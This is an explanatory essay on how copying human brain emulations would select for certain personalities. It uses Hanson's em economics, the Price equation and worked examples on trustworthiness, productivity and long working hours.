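# Which Personalities Spread When Human Minds Can Be Copied

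## What is a copied mind, and why would copies compete?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the idea since the 1990s, calls such a program an "em". Ems interest economists and philosophers largely because software is cheap to copy. A firm that wants another good lawyer today must find someone who has trained for years, whereas a firm with an em of a good lawyer could run another copy on a spare computer. Some people might then exist in billions of copies while most had none, and the character of the population would depend heavily on who was copied. When a population's make-up shifts because some members leave more copies than others, the change is called selection.

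### What one could do with an em

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explained how an em (there called an "upload") could be made before anyone understood how brains produce thought. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, behave and change state in response to signals. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond as the original brain did. Programmers do much the same when they port old software to a new machine without understanding the program.

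Copying an em means reading out the mind's state and writing it to a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical for an instant, with the same memories and skills, and then their experiences differ. Saving an em means storing that state as a file. An em who loses her hardware can restart from her last backup, missing only what happened since. Hanson estimated in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) that ems could afford a backup at least every five minutes of their own experienced time. An em's speed depends on how much hardware she gets, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a huge range. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly three years in a day.

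An owner can also delete an em. In Hanson's em economy, most work is done by "spurs", copies that are started for one short task and end or retire when they finish it. He expects ems to think of a spur's ending more as something they choose not to remember than as a death. The founder is the person whose brain supplies the first copy, and all the copies descended from the founder make up a clan. A lineage is one line of descent within the clan, in which each copy is made from the one before it.

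### Emulating a brain and imitating a person

A language model trained on someone's writing can also act as that person, up to a point, but it is not an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives a language model trained on a diary as an example that falls short. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

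"Imitation" is the wider word and takes in both cases: any system that acts as a given person would, whatever its insides.

### How far each has come

Emulating a human is a long way off. It requires a wiring map of the brain, recordings of its neurons at work, and a model that combines the two. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete map so far in September, that of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and the paper calls modelling it out of reach for now. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and as of 2025 human checkers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording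 lags further behind. No team has yet recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, and for the worm *C. elegans* the figure is about half.

Running a small brain is possible in a crude way. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, that the engineers chose by hand how brain signals steer the body, and that separately trained controllers produce the walking. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, another group showed that a network built on a worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that the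 brain model is right.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation from Fudan University as the closest anyone has come to emulating a brain at human scale. The simulation had all 86 billion neurons, but most of its wiring was guessed. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many brains, so these emulations would have no single founder.

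Some projects with similar names have different goals. Stanford's Digital Brain Project plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026). Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a model of brain activity, far from a neuron-by-neuron copy.

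Imitation by language model, by contrast, already exists, usually under the name "digital twin". In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, heavily revised in 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues gave 1,052 Americans a two-hour interview and a set of surveys, then had a model answer further questions as each of them. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the twins matched their originals' answers 72.8% of the time, while people who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Guessing the most common answer for everybody already scores 59.3%, so the twins are less close to their originals than the first two figures suggest.

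Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined this weakness in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how each person differs from others, and used repeated answers to separate lasting differences from noise. Most of the lasting difference was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz and dislikes coriander more than most people do. The models recovered about a tenth of that part, while a person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Longer descriptions of the person and newer models helped little, and both models that other researchers had trained further on human answers did worse than before that training. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they represent, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models' predictions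 of personality scores stayed near population averages.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to, because twins do best on political opinions. The models in the study by Ahn and colleagues recovered about a quarter of what was particular to the person on questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the other questions. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, including trust games and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. In these games, twins built from interviews and surveys did no better than those given only a person's age, sex and similar facts, and they tended to choose whatever paid best. So today's twins are weakest at predicting how people treat others when money is at stake, which is close to what one would most want to know about a mind before copying it.

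### The contract lawyer

Hanson made the classic argument about competition among copies in a 1994 essay. He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, spouse and job, and the copy would start with none of these. For simplicity, he assumes she doesn't care whether there are more of her. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough at contract law to reach some minimum standard of living.

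Now suppose that nobody offers to pay. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer, repay the loan out of wages, and still have a life worth living. Hanson gives no formula, but the condition is easy to write down. Let *w* be the yearly wage, *r* the yearly repayment on the hardware, and *m* the least income on which she would want a copy of herself to live. She agrees whenever

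*w* − *r* ≥ *m*.

Her savings do not appear in it because lenders supply the money. Copying can therefore go as fast as factories can make hardware and the trade can absorb new lawyers. If she has feelings about copies, such as enjoying their company or disliking the competition for work, those feelings change only *m*.

The copies can reason the same way, and so can their copies. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little, and copying stops only when *w* has fallen to *m* + *r*. Perhaps most uploaded lawyers would refuse to make copies, as Hanson grants, but their refusal does not stop the wage from falling. Suppose the wage starts at $100,000 and repayments are $10,000 a year. Most uploaded lawyers refuse to make a copy that would have less than $60,000 left to live on, so they stop copying once the wage drops to $70,000. A few would settle for $15,000, so they keep copying until the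 wage reaches $25,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the old ones have lost their work, and the trade consists largely of copies of those few people. If one of them accepts less than all the others, her copies alone may make up much of the trade.

Hanson notes in a footnote that wages fall all the way only if the people willing to copy at low pay are too numerous to agree to keep wages high. If there were only one such person, and all the copies in that person's clan acted together, the clan could limit its numbers and live well, as a monopolist does. Hanson expects some clans to try this. For wages to fall all the way, either several clans must compete or the copies within a clan must each decide for themselves.

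The argument also applies to jobs that no upload has been trained to do. If a job pays enough to cover the cost of training, someone will also lend money for that, and the trained upload can then be copied thousands of times. Hanson expects the process to be slower and more uneven than this argument suggests. Early uploads without proper bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors', people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and a thousand copies of one mind may lack fresh ideas. Total wealth should rise even as wages fall, so people who own shares or land could be better off.

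Wages could stop falling at either of two levels. They might settle above subsistence if no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making for less. Or they might fall to the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and support a copy needs to run. Hanson thought that people's values would not keep wages above subsistence for long, because falling pay favours those willing to copy themselves for little.

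### What the argument takes for granted

Competition among copies lowers wages only if copying is cheap compared with what a worker earns. If the first scan is expensive but copying is cheap, the first people scanned get a large head start, and Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost all jobs. Lenders also have to be free to lend, copies have to be free to take up any trade, and the law has to permit all this. A cap on the number of copies would keep wages up, though Hanson doubts that governments could enforce one without strong worldwide surveillance, since copying could move to another country or go underground.

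He also assumes that engineers can make only small adjustments to minds, so an em's personality depends largely on its founder's. If engineers could make any em content with little, or good at any job, it would hardly matter whose brain they had started from.

The assumption that has held up worst is that AI built without copying brains would come later than ems. In *The Age of Em*, such AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. But AI systems built without brain scans already do skilled work, while human ems are still decades away. The contract lawyer may lose her job to AI before she can upload. Hanson remarked in 1994 that the computers of the day might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer. The wage argument still applies, because it needs only a worker that others can copy, and a language model is one. However, the company that owns the model now decides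 whether to copy it, and it need not ask whether the next copy would find its life worth living, so the wage floor is the cost of running the model.

### The em economy in figures

Hanson estimated in 2016 that once about 1,000 people have been scanned to make competing ems, and about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If ten billion em workers were divided equally among those clans, each founder would have ten million copies. He also estimated that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how fast today's factories could reproduce their own mass and how growth has accelerated in the past. The whole era might last one or two calendar years, which an em running at a thousand times human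 speed would experience as a millennium or more.

These figures are assumptions for a scenario. Hanson says he chose values either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple to work with, and he seems to have chosen the repeated figure of a thousand for simplicity. Whether there are a few dozen founders or a thousand, a tiny and unrepresentative group would supply nearly all the minds at work.

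### Why this matters for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers hope to build AI as an imitation of a person others already trust. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated human "would constitute aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", meaning a generally capable AI with broadly human aims. Its concern is that such a mind would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Schons began working on brain emulation in the hope of making AI share human values, but is less sure of that hope now that AI is advancing so fast.

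The case for imitation usually starts with one person and one faithful copy. Hanson's argument concerns what happens later, when copies are for hire and someone must choose which to make more of. A laboratory can interview a person for months before copying them, but it can't control whose copies its competitors run. If pay and productivity determine which copies multiply, most working minds may come from people whom nobody chose for being trustworthy.

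## How does copying change the average personality of a population?

Hanson argues that copies of a few people would make up most of a workforce. Whether that workforce is less trustworthy than the public depends on those people's other traits. Trustworthiness here means a disposition to keep commitments and not to harm or deceive those who rely on you, even when you would gain by doing otherwise. Biologists have studied the general problem for about a century, and their mathematics is simpler for copied minds than for animals.

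### Three conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds leave more offspring than others (unequal copying), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference (inheritance). When all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

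Lewontin wrote that selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including culture, so it can also work through copying files. His list of conditions does not include scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up more and more of the total. Selection would therefore continue in an em economy with work for everybody, because a clan that doubles every week would still outgrow one that doubles every month.

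Ems would easily meet all three conditions. Founders would differ from one another as people do, a copy would closely resemble its original, and employers would want some people far more than others. Selection could also be deliberate. Hanson expected investors to look for the people whose copies were most likely to repay a loan, which would change the population faster than undirected natural selection does.

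### How copying differs from birth

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) compares human reproduction with the copying of minds. A human child mixes the genes of two parents, spends nine months in the womb, takes fifteen to twenty years to grow up, and inherits none of its parents' skills or knowledge. A copied mind starts as a trained adult and can begin copying itself at once, so with enough hardware the population can double in minutes or hours.

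Animal breeders use the formula *h*²*S* to calculate how much selection changes the average of the next generation (Svensson 2023, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*). *S* is how far the chosen parents' average is above that of their generation, and *h*² is the heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add up. If the parents average one unit above their generation and the heritability is 0.4, their offspring average only 0.4 units above it. Fresh copies of the parents average the full unit above it, as if the heritability were 1.

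Copying also keeps what the original learned, whereas a trained dog's puppies don't inherit its training. If twenty years of practice have made a lawyer quick and cynical, her copies start out quick and cynical. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits "Lamarckian", and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the same word for AI systems in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned.

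When generations are short, a small advantage quickly becomes a large one. Suppose two clans start out the same size and one of them makes 1% more copies in each round. After 1,000 rounds it is about 21,000 times as large as the other. That would take 25,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but only six weeks with one round an hour. Factories could not build computers that fast for long, but owners don't need new ones, because they can stop one em and load another onto the same machine.

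Hanson compared selection among copied minds with selection among human families. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century. Given enough generations, people who value very large families might come to dominate the human population, but the world currently changes too fast for such slow selection to keep up. Copying could make selection fast enough to keep up again.

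However, a personality that wants many copies will keep spreading only if someone can pay for them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload who wants the largest possible clan. Her copies share the wish, so they copy themselves too, and soon the clan can't pay its electricity bill. Hanson expected such clans to grow for a while and then lose ground to those that earned the best long-term return on each copy.

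### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For ems, the symbols mean the following.

- *z* is a founder's score on some trait, such as trustworthiness, and *z̄* is the average score of the founders.
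- Δ*z̄* is the average score of all the copies minus the average score of the founders.
- *w* is the number of copies that descend from a founder (no longer the wage, as in the contract lawyer's case), and *w̄* is the average number per founder.
- Δ*z* is the average score of one founder's copies minus that founder's own score.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*. For each founder, multiply *w* − *w̄* by *z* − *z̄*, then average the results. It is positive if high scorers get more copies and negative if they get fewer.
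- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of *w* times Δ*z* over all founders.

The equation follows from the definitions. The average score among the copies is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*, because each founder counts once for each of their copies. Subtracting *z̄* turns the part without Δ*z* into (E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*)/*w̄*, which is the covariance of *w* and *z* divided by *w̄*.

The first term, selection between people, is the change in the average that occurs because some founders have more copies than others. The second, change within lineages, is the change that occurs because copies have come to differ from their founder. Each clan's change is weighted by its size, so a small shift in a huge clan can outweigh a large shift in a tiny one.

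Suppose two founders, Ann and Ben, score 8 and 4 out of ten for trustworthiness, an average of 6. Firms run one copy of Ann and three of Ben. Ann's copy stays as she was, but the work makes each of Ben's copies slightly less trustworthy, lowering their scores to 3. The four copies average 4.25, which is 1.75 below the founders' average. Selection accounts for 1 point of this fall, since four unchanged copies would have averaged 5. Change within Ben's lineages accounts for the other 0.75.

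Some biologists think the Price equation is empty, and critics have compared it to the advice that you win at football by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a definition of selection that applies to anything that leaves descendants. He replies to the football comparison that a child learning the game does need to know that goals decide it. For copied minds, the equation is mainly useful for separating two kinds of argument. Someone who thinks copying will make a population less trustworthy must believe that firms tend to copy less trustworthy people, that copies become less trustworthy, or both, and these beliefs need different evidence.

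The Price equation does not identify causes either. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only with added assumptions about what causes what. A negative covariance between number of copies and trustworthiness could arise because employers avoid scrupulous people, or because they pick fast workers who happen to be less scrupulous. The covariance would be the same in both cases, but in the second, better tests of character might be enough to change which copies employers buy.

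### A worked example

Let *T* be a founder's trustworthiness and *P* the founder's productivity. Suppose each trait follows a standard normal distribution among founders, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two traits, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if more productive founders tend to be less trustworthy.

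Employers look only at productivity. They run copies of each founder in proportion to exp(β*P), where P is the founder's productivity and β measures how strongly employers favour it. At β = 0, every founder gets the same number of copies. At β = 1, each extra standard deviation of productivity multiplies a founder's copies by about 2.7. The copies do not change afterwards, so the second term of the Price equation is zero.

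The height of the bell curve at productivity *P* is proportional to exp(−*P*²/2). Multiplying this height by the number of copies, which is proportional to exp(β*P*), gives exp(−*P*²/2 + β*P*), which is a constant times exp(−(*P* − β)²/2). This is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to β, so the average productivity of the population rises by β.

If the two traits follow a joint bell curve, trustworthiness has one part that goes along with productivity and one that does not:

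*T* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) *ε*

Here *ε* is a standard normal quantity unrelated to *P*. Choosing by productivity leaves the average of *ε* at zero, while the average of *P* rises to β. Average trustworthiness therefore changes by

Cov(*w*, *T*)/*w̄* = ρβ.

With β = 1 and ρ = −0.2, average trustworthiness falls by 0.2 standard deviations, so the average copy is about as trustworthy as a founder at the 42nd percentile. With ρ = +0.2, it rises by the same amount, to the 58th percentile. Employers are indifferent to trustworthiness in both cases, and the sign of the correlation alone determines whether it rises or falls. The values of ±0.2 are illustrations, and either would be a weak correlation, accounting for 4% of the variance in trustworthiness.

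### Traits that come along with others

In this example, biologists would call trustworthiness a correlated trait, because it changes when employers select a different trait that tends to go with it. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) shows how to separate this kind of change from the change caused by selecting a trait directly. It uses regression to estimate how each trait affects survival or reproduction when the other traits stay the same.

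CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* gives the example of the finches on Daphne Major in the Galápagos. Most of them died in a drought in 1977, when the small seeds ran out and the birds had to crack large ones. The survivors were heavier than the birds before the drought, with deeper and longer beaks. A regression showed that weight and beak depth helped birds survive, but gave no evidence that beak length did. Beak length may have increased only because birds with deep beaks tend to have long ones. This method can mislead if nobody measured the trait that matters.

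The average value of a trait can fall even while selection favours higher values. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) gives figures from Lande and Arnold's study of 94 bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. A larger thorax helped a bug survive if its other measurements stayed the same, which alone would have raised average thorax size by 0.58 standard deviations. But bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, which were a strong disadvantage, and this lowered average thorax size by about 0.53. Two smaller effects lowered it by another 0.12. The survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average, though by too little to rule out chance.

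Average trustworthiness could also fall among ems whose employers value it. Suppose firms run copies in proportion to exp(β*P* + γ*T*), where γ measures how strongly they favour trustworthiness for its own sake. The average of *T* then changes by γ + ρβ. With β = 1, γ = 0.1 and ρ = −0.2, it falls by 0.1, even though every firm would pick the more trustworthy of two equally productive people. With the same β and ρ, γ would have to be at least 0.2 to keep the average from falling.

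In animals, much of this correlated change disappears in the next generation, because offspring inherit the link between two traits only so far as it is genetic. This is why Svensson treats selection and the evolutionary response to it as separate processes. Copying carries over the whole person, so it preserves every correlation among the founders, including those that come from upbringing, training or the way firms recruited them. If the first people to volunteer for scanning were productive and reckless, recklessness would spread with productivity, however the two traits were related in the general public. AI agents show correlated change too. When Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged agents only for the length of their answers in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, accuracy collapsed as well.

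### One founder out of a thousand

If copies never change, several rounds of copying have the same effect as one stronger round. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 multiply each founder's copies by exp(5*P*), as one round at β = 5 would. In a real group of founders, enough rounds will leave only the clan of the most productive member, and the average will then stop moving. The formula ρβ has no such limit because it assumes a bell curve, which has no upper end.

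Suppose there are 1,000 founders. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The expected trustworthiness of the most productive founder is ρ times that, or −0.65 if ρ = −0.2 and +0.65 if ρ = +0.2. But such a weak correlation barely helps predict any one founder's trustworthiness. Once productivity is known, the standard deviation of trustworthiness is still about √(1 − 0.04), or 0.98, compared with 1 for a founder chosen at random.

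| Who supplies the whole population | Expected *T* | Standard deviation | Chance that *T* is below average | Chance that *T* is below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person picked at random | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| The most productive of 1,000, ρ = −0.2 | −0.65 | 0.98 | 75% | about 8% |
| The most productive of 1,000, ρ = +0.2 | +0.65 | 0.98 | 25% | between 0.3% and 0.4% |

A person who scores below −2 is less trustworthy than about 98% of people. The winner is more than three times as likely as a randomly chosen person to score that low if the correlation is bad, and much less likely if it is good. Even with the bad correlation, the winner has a one in four chance of being more trustworthy than average.

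Among the original 1,000 founders, about 23 score below −2, and the others can refuse to deal with them, watch them or lock them up. When one founder supplies everybody, the 8% in the last column is the chance that the whole population is like those 23. Concentration adds this risk even when the correlation is zero. Expected trustworthiness is then exactly average, but the population's actual trustworthiness depends on which founder happens to be copied.

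Spreading the copies over more founders quickly reduces the danger. If the ten most productive of the 1,000 each supply a tenth of the population, and ρ = −0.2, the chance that the population's average falls below −2 drops from 8% to around one in a million. The expected average improves only from −0.65 to about −0.53, because adding founders averages out chance differences in their characters but leaves most of the shift that comes from the correlation.

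A larger pool of candidates makes that shift bigger. In *The Age of Em*, about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. If their founders were the thousand most productive people among eight billion, their average productivity would be about 5.3 on this scale, and with ρ = −0.2 their average trustworthiness would be close to −1.1. With that many founders, luck would hardly affect the average. Nobody knows whether bell curves or correlations hold so far from the average, so these figures are only a rough guide. The calculations also assume that the founders' characters are independent. Ten founders who shared a profession or passed the same recruiter's test might share a flaw, and would then protect the population much less than ten unrelated people.

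### Where selection stops

Gardner shows that the first term of the Price equation equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is how many more copies, relative to the average, go with each additional unit of the trait, and the variance measures how much the trait differs across the population. If either is zero, selection on that trait stops. For example, if one clan has replaced all the others and its copies are identical, the variance is zero and employers have nobody different to choose. Selection among unchanged copies can therefore fill the population with copies of the best founder, but it can't produce anyone better or worse than the people first scanned.

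Some variety might survive. Few people are both brilliant surgeons and brilliant accountants, so different trades could end up with copies of different founders. If employers cared only about output, two equally productive clans could also share a trade indefinitely, however much they differed in honesty. The variance in trustworthiness would then remain, but the slope would be zero.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) makes the same point about AI. A language model that copies its own file of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes perfect copies, so its descendants don't vary and can't evolve. Hintze also built small models that reproduce with errors. Each one writes out a text that is both the program that trains its offspring and the material the offspring learns. In the first version, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies of their parents and every error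 was fatal. Hintze then added comments that the program ignores, and a harmless misspelling appeared in one comment. The model that made the error passed it to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those passed it to all 20 of its own. Selection tends to lower the rate of such errors, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its rate to zero and so end its evolution.

An em's file can be copied as exactly as a file of weights, but an em keeps learning while it runs. New founders would bring variation from outside, and the copies' experiences would create it within each clan. Frank shows that the Price equation also applies inside a group, so if copies of one person become different and employers copy some more than others, selection can begin again among people who were once identical.

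## Would copying favour people who work all the time for little pay?

When the pay for a job falls, most people stop agreeing to make copies for it, and the trade fills with copies of those who still agree. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected these people to be capable, willing to work for little, and glad to be alive even when life is hard. Their values, however unusual today, would soon become normal.

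He explains in a footnote that by low pay he meant low pay for each piece of work. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast as her rivals can charge less per contract and still earn more per hour. Falling prices therefore favour quick workers as well as frugal ones.

The lenders who speed up this selection would look for values that can be changed as well as extreme ones. Once copies of the most extreme founders had taken over, further change would depend on how far values shift with age or hardship. Some owners might try to force such shifts with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting the same saved mind for each trial. Hanson did not recommend this, and suspected that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

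Attitudes to deletion would change too. Suppose a trial copy costs $1,000 to run and has a one in ten chance of finding work worth $20,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and loses its hardware. An em who sees that as death will refuse to make the copy. Another may see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, a comparison Hanson makes. She will make the copy, and her clan will gain $1,000 on average from each attempt.

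Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. Early ems probably could not have children, since nobody would know how to build a baby's brain or model its growth. Even later, a child would be a poor investment, because trained adults could offer new perspectives more cheaply. Selection would then favour people who can do without children.

### Why the poorest would not win

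The long-run return that determines which lineages grow also limits how poor ems become, because Hanson counts spending on training and leisure as investment. A lineage loses ground if it is too cautious or too reckless about copying. An em also loses if she saves money by giving up rest that would have improved her later work. Selection removes only what Hanson calls "frills", spending that does not pay for itself, such as a holiday that is pleasant but does not restore an em's concentration.

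The best attitude to risk also depends on long-run results. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997) summarises work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors do best under asexual reproduction. The most successful are as patient as possible, hold beliefs close to the truth, and value wealth on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a small fortune matters as much to them as doubling a large one.

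The logarithm appears because returns multiply. Suppose a lineage stakes everything, each round, on a venture that is equally likely to triple its wealth or destroy nine tenths of it. Average wealth grows by 55% a round. But one good round and one bad round leave the lineage with 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of what it had, so nearly every lineage that keeps playing is ruined. Selection would therefore favour ems who take bold risks with a single copy but are cautious with the clan's whole fortune.

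### The economic model behind the argument

Hanson's essay cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) to support the general claim that selection shapes what people want. In the paper's economic model, the size of the population depends on how people work, save and consume. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that lead to the most descendants, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

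People in this equilibrium care about their descendants as much as about themselves. Let *u*₀ be the well-being of a person in the present generation, *u*₁ that of a person in the next, and so on. Economists usually assume that people maximise

*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …

where δ is below 1, so later generations count for less. In the model, selection leaves people who act as if δ = 1. They follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which is to save at the rate that gives every generation the highest level of consumption it can keep up. Real people do not quite do this. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden-rule rate.

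In the model, a harsh environment makes each extra bit of consumption more valuable and keeps the population sparse. Collins explains that selection then favours a taste for work and for building up capital. An em economy would be harsh in the first respect, since each dollar would matter a great deal to an em on a subsistence wage, but it would be extremely crowded. The model therefore gives more support to the idea that selection can change how much people like working than to Hanson's prediction about ems.

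The model treats consuming more as the same thing as leaving more descendants, as Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness*. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, think this may be defensible, because consumption can include what parents spend on children. The assumption is a bigger problem for ems than for the farmers and foragers the model was meant to describe, because a dollar an em spends on comfort can't also pay for a copy. Collins notes another weakness, which is that the model assumes nobody steals savings.

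Copying may also favour more patient people than sexual reproduction does. According to Collins and colleagues, Alan Rogers argued in 1994 that selection should make a mother value a benefit to the next generation half as much as the same benefit to herself, though later researchers disputed his assumptions. A child carries only half of its mother's genes, while a copy carries over everything from its original. Hanson therefore expected asexual reproduction to favour longer time horizons, and he predicted a future of patient, cautious people instead of the reckless young men of science fiction.

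### The personality in *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em*, Hanson's fuller account from 2016, describes the most productive clans as smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and not neurotic. Their members tend to be married, religious, gritty, mindful and early risers. They are about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and they are workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours a day as they experience time.

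Psychologists use the "Big Five" traits to describe personality: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience. Hanson's case for conscientiousness has the most support. *Personality, capability, and context*, a review of thirty years of Big Five research, lists a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses that found consistent links between the Big Five and performance. *Incremental Validity of Character Strengths as Predictors of Job Performance* found that, of the five traits, conscientiousness usually had the strongest link to productive behaviour at work.

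The link between conscientiousness and performance is weak, however. Dang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, reanalysed 84 studies of 45,477 university students. Students one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness did about 0.2 standard deviations better academically, with the other four traits held equal. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between Athletes’ Big Five Model of Personality and Athletic Performance*, found an effect of 0.178 for athletes. Neither study measured job performance, but a meta-analysis of workers in South Africa, described in *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa*, found that conscientiousness barely predicted overall performance. The paper attributes this partly to the performance scores, which mostly came from reviews used to decide pay or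 promotion.

Strong selection for productivity would also raise conscientiousness, even if the two are only weakly correlated. If the correlation is 0.2 and both traits follow bell curves, the thousand most productive people in the world would average about the 86th percentile for conscientiousness. A population copied from them would be noticeably diligent, but many people alive today are more conscientious than its average member.

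Predictions about extraversion are less certain. Dang and colleagues found that extraverted students did slightly worse, other traits being equal, while a South Korean study listed in *Personality, capability, and context* found that extraversion and agreeableness helped restaurant staff. *How is personality related to research performance?* summarises earlier research which found that some traits matter in every job and others only in a few. Clans of waiters might therefore differ a good deal in temperament from clans of mathematicians.

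### Would a 12-hour day pay?

Working twelve hours a day with no days off adds up to 84 hours a week, or 4,380 a year. *Labor, Leisure, and Law* (2025) quotes a 2014 figure of about 1,800 hours a year for the average American employee.

Some people already work nearly as much as ems would and say they enjoy it. *Long-hours junkies neglect home and family life* (Pitcher 2006) reports a survey in which 45% of top executives had "extreme" jobs of 60 hours a week or more. Among extreme workers worldwide, 76% loved their jobs, though many had little time for holidays or family. Executives are highly selected, but so are founders, and the em economy needs only about a thousand founders.

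Researchers usually use the word "workaholic" for people less happy than those Hanson describes. A Norwegian team, as reported by Medical Xpress (2014), defines workaholics as people who work excessively and compulsively. Fortune (2015) distinguishes enthusiasts, who want to work, from addicts, who feel that they must, and calls the happy workaholic rather rare. Hanson's profile, which combines very long hours with low neuroticism, fits the happy workaholic. Such people could be rare and still fill the workforce, since one person can supply ten million workers, but a lender would have to tell enthusiasts from addicts.

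It is less clear that the extra hours produce much. In *Great at Work*, the management researcher Morten Hansen (2018) recalls working 60 to 90 hours a week in his first job. He told CareerBuilder, in *Success Is Not About Working Harder*, that his later data on top performers showed little extra return beyond 50 hours a week. Naked Capitalism (2018) quotes a campaigner for shorter hours who says that output per worker per day rose after the English parliament limited the working day to ten hours in 1848. An advocate's summary is weak evidence, but it agrees with Hansen's figures.

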